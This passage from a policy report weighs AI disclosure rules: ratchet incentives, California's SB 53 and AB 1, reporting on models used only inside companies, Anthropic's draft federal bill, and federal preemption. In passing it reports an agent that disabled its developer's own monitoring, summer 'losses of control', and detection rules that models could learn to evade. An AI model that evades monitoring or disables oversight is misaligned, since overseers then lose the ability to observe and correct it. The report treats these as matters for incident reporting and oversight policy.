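If the law automatically copies whatever the developer volunteers, the developer gets −12 for publishing and 0 for staying silent, so it stays silent. If the outcome of the review does not depend on this developer's behavior, publishing is better in both columns. The ratchet therefore deters only companies that think their own disclosure could bring about the rule. Even a company whose silence would certainly prevent the rule should publish if it thinks the chance that publishing will lead to the rule is below 62.5 percent.

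A longer delay also helps. If the automatic rule took effect only after five years, the developer would break even by publishing, and with any longer delay it would gain, but five years is a very long time in AI.

Some developers may want their own practices to become compulsory. If making competitors publish were worth another 3 a year to the developer in the example, it would gain 1 a year under the rule instead of losing 2. Anthropic supported SB 53, which turned much of its practice into law, and then began publishing risk reports that the law did not require. That is evidence against a strong ratchet effect at Anthropic, but not at companies that oppose stricter rules.

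Japan has used something close to automatic updating for the energy efficiency targets of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products. Since 1999 its Top Runner program has based these targets on the most efficient product on the market and given manufacturers several years to meet them. Manufacturers kept improving and often beat their targets. But an efficient refrigerator saves its owner money, so manufacturers could win customers by improving even if a tougher target followed. Few AI customers gain that much from a detailed safety report.

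An automatic rule for AI might make a disclosure compulsory once most large developers published it. With five developers, two could publish without triggering the rule, but a third would trigger it. If none of the other three wanted to do that, only two would publish. The rule would also make common boilerplate compulsory as readily as useful evidence.

SB 53 has almost the opposite problem, because the required contents of disclosures stay the same until the legislature acts. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies must disclose, not what they must disclose, so volunteering a new kind of test result can't make it compulsory through this process.

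That may be tolerable in California. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even with general agreement. ARI, an advocacy group, wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

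| | Automatic updating | SB 53's annual recommendations | Regular review by an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Required contents | Who is covered, if the legislature agrees | Both |
| Reason to hold back | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Main weakness | Copies common practice, good or bad | Required contents go out of date | Depends on the agency's skill and independence |

Having an agency review the disclosure requirements every two years seems the best compromise. The agency should start from what readers and evaluators could not find out, not from what the most open company publishes. It could give at least a year's notice of new requirements and let companies that already publish the information keep their own format for a while. Companies would still have some reason to hold back, because officials can't ignore evidence that a practice is feasible, but no company could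 be sure that holding back would prevent a rule.

### Models used only inside a company

SB 53 barely specifies what a company's confidential summaries of internal-use risk must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models used internally. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's computing systems. They include models that the public can also use, because these may still have unusual access and influence inside the company.

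They give priority to four questions that they think would be useful to outsiders and place little burden on companies. They recommend a high-level public report and a more detailed confidential one, but leave the exact division to future work. One possible division is:

| Priority question | Public report | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| What worrying behavior does the company monitor, and how will it respond? | Types of behavior and planned responses | Detection rules that a model could learn to evade |
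| How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models? | Areas where they are well ahead | Scores and plans for future models |
| What safeguards are in place? | Types of safeguard, and whether the company has stress-tested them | Unfixed weaknesses |
| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | The percentage and the method | Which parts get no review |

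The answer to the fourth question would be a specific fact that outsiders could compare between companies and over time, but the percentage would need a careful definition. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and experts review 900 of them. The company could report 90 percent even if the 900 were minor corrections and the other 100 altered how it trained its most powerful model. An evaluator could examine a sample of the unreviewed changes to see whether the percentage was misleading.

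Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, because a system card appears only with a release and may leave out internal work unrelated to the released model. A report could be short if little had changed, which would save time but could also encourage boilerplate, so a rule should require fresh answers to the four questions every time.

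The researchers did not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, but they expect most of the work to come at the beginning, because companies can later adapt the confidential summaries they already write under SB 53. Publishing some facts could also do harm. If a company disclosed a sudden increase in the share of computing power it devotes to internal models, competitors might speed up their own AI research. Where a summary would not remove the danger, the researchers suggest giving such figures only to regulators or evaluators.

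The researchers also argue that companies have little incentive to mislead in these reports, because their published frameworks create a written record. But that record would expose a false report only if somebody later learned the truth. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what happens inside a company and call for stronger external oversight.

Charnock and colleagues warn that developers could treat their proposals as "a ceiling rather than a floor", and respond by calling their list incomplete. A law could do more to prevent this by making answers to the four priority questions compulsory and public, and by awarding points for answering the other 11. The safe harbor could cover those voluntary answers, including honest accounts of safeguards that failed a stress test. Anthropic already publishes some of this information in its risk reports, so it would probably have less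 to add than its competitors.

### Proposals in late 2026

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training, but its definition of a serious incident, which Constantin quotes, covers only threats to another organization's security and confidential information. That would probably include the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring and harmed nobody else. OpenAI proposed to deal with cases like the second through stronger cybersecurity requirements during development, so disclosing them could remain voluntary.

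Extending the duty could also reduce what the public learns. If OpenAI had owed the state a confidential report on the July attack, its lawyers might have advised it to file the report and publish nothing. Requiring a short public notice for each incident, perhaps after a delay for security repairs, would prevent confidential reports from replacing public disclosure.

The Carnegie report of November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, is mainly a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It calls on California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also says California must decide early how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That decision could matter most for crowding out, because a vague framework leaves outsiders little to check. Two contributors have since moved to Anthropic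 and OpenAI, which have a stake in these decisions.

California Governor Newsom's administration went further a week later. Its *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and more transparency about automated AI research.

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would put much of this into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) notes that much of what the public knows about recent incidents came from companies' voluntary reports, and argues that accountability cannot depend on their willingness to share. The bill would require developers to:

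- report a wider range of incidents, including the summer's losses of control, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk
- assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release
- accept evaluators assigned by the state, if they are large frontier developers

The evaluators would work inside the companies, so they could check both mandatory and voluntary claims against internal records. The state could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. But if ordinary incident reports stay confidential, AB 1 would have the same weakness as OpenAI's proposal.

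AB 1 would also cover more companies. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, it lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's. It would define a large frontier developer by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by revenue. A company that spends heavily on models but has little revenue could no longer escape the main duties. Fewer capable developers could therefore stay silent while their larger competitors report, as exempt companies did in Germany. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects it to need technical corrections.

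Anthropic has promoted a draft federal bill to members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

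This is a weaker guarantee of independence than AB 1's, because an evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on one result may still want to be hired again. The draft would also let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and warns that the draft could prevent stronger regulation later.

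Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

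### Federal preemption and the other kind of ceiling

Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws, which is called federal preemption. People often describe preemption with the same floor-and-ceiling metaphor as crowding out. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states should stay free to require more than federal law does. In this report, a ceiling is the most that companies choose to publish. Even if Congress forbade states to require any more disclosure, developers could still publish as much as they liked.

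Federal preemption of state laws could increase or reduce what companies volunteer. A developer that publishes test results in the hope of avoiding stricter state laws would lose that motive if states could no longer pass them, but one that worries a state will make its voluntary practices mandatory would have less reason to hold back. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a federal agency could still raise the minimum.

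Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single preemptive law because a patchwork of state rules is, in Londono's view, costly and confusing. One set of forms might also leave companies more staff time for voluntary reports. But a weak federal law would be harder to correct than a weak state law, and researchers could no longer compare states with different rules. In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

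SB 53 contains a way to reduce duplicate work without preempting state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognize federal rules on incident reporting if they are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as a violation of California law. If the federal rules no longer meet that standard, the office must withdraw its recognition. Congress could apply the same idea to frameworks and risk reports by letting companies file one document everywhere and letting each state ask for an additional page.
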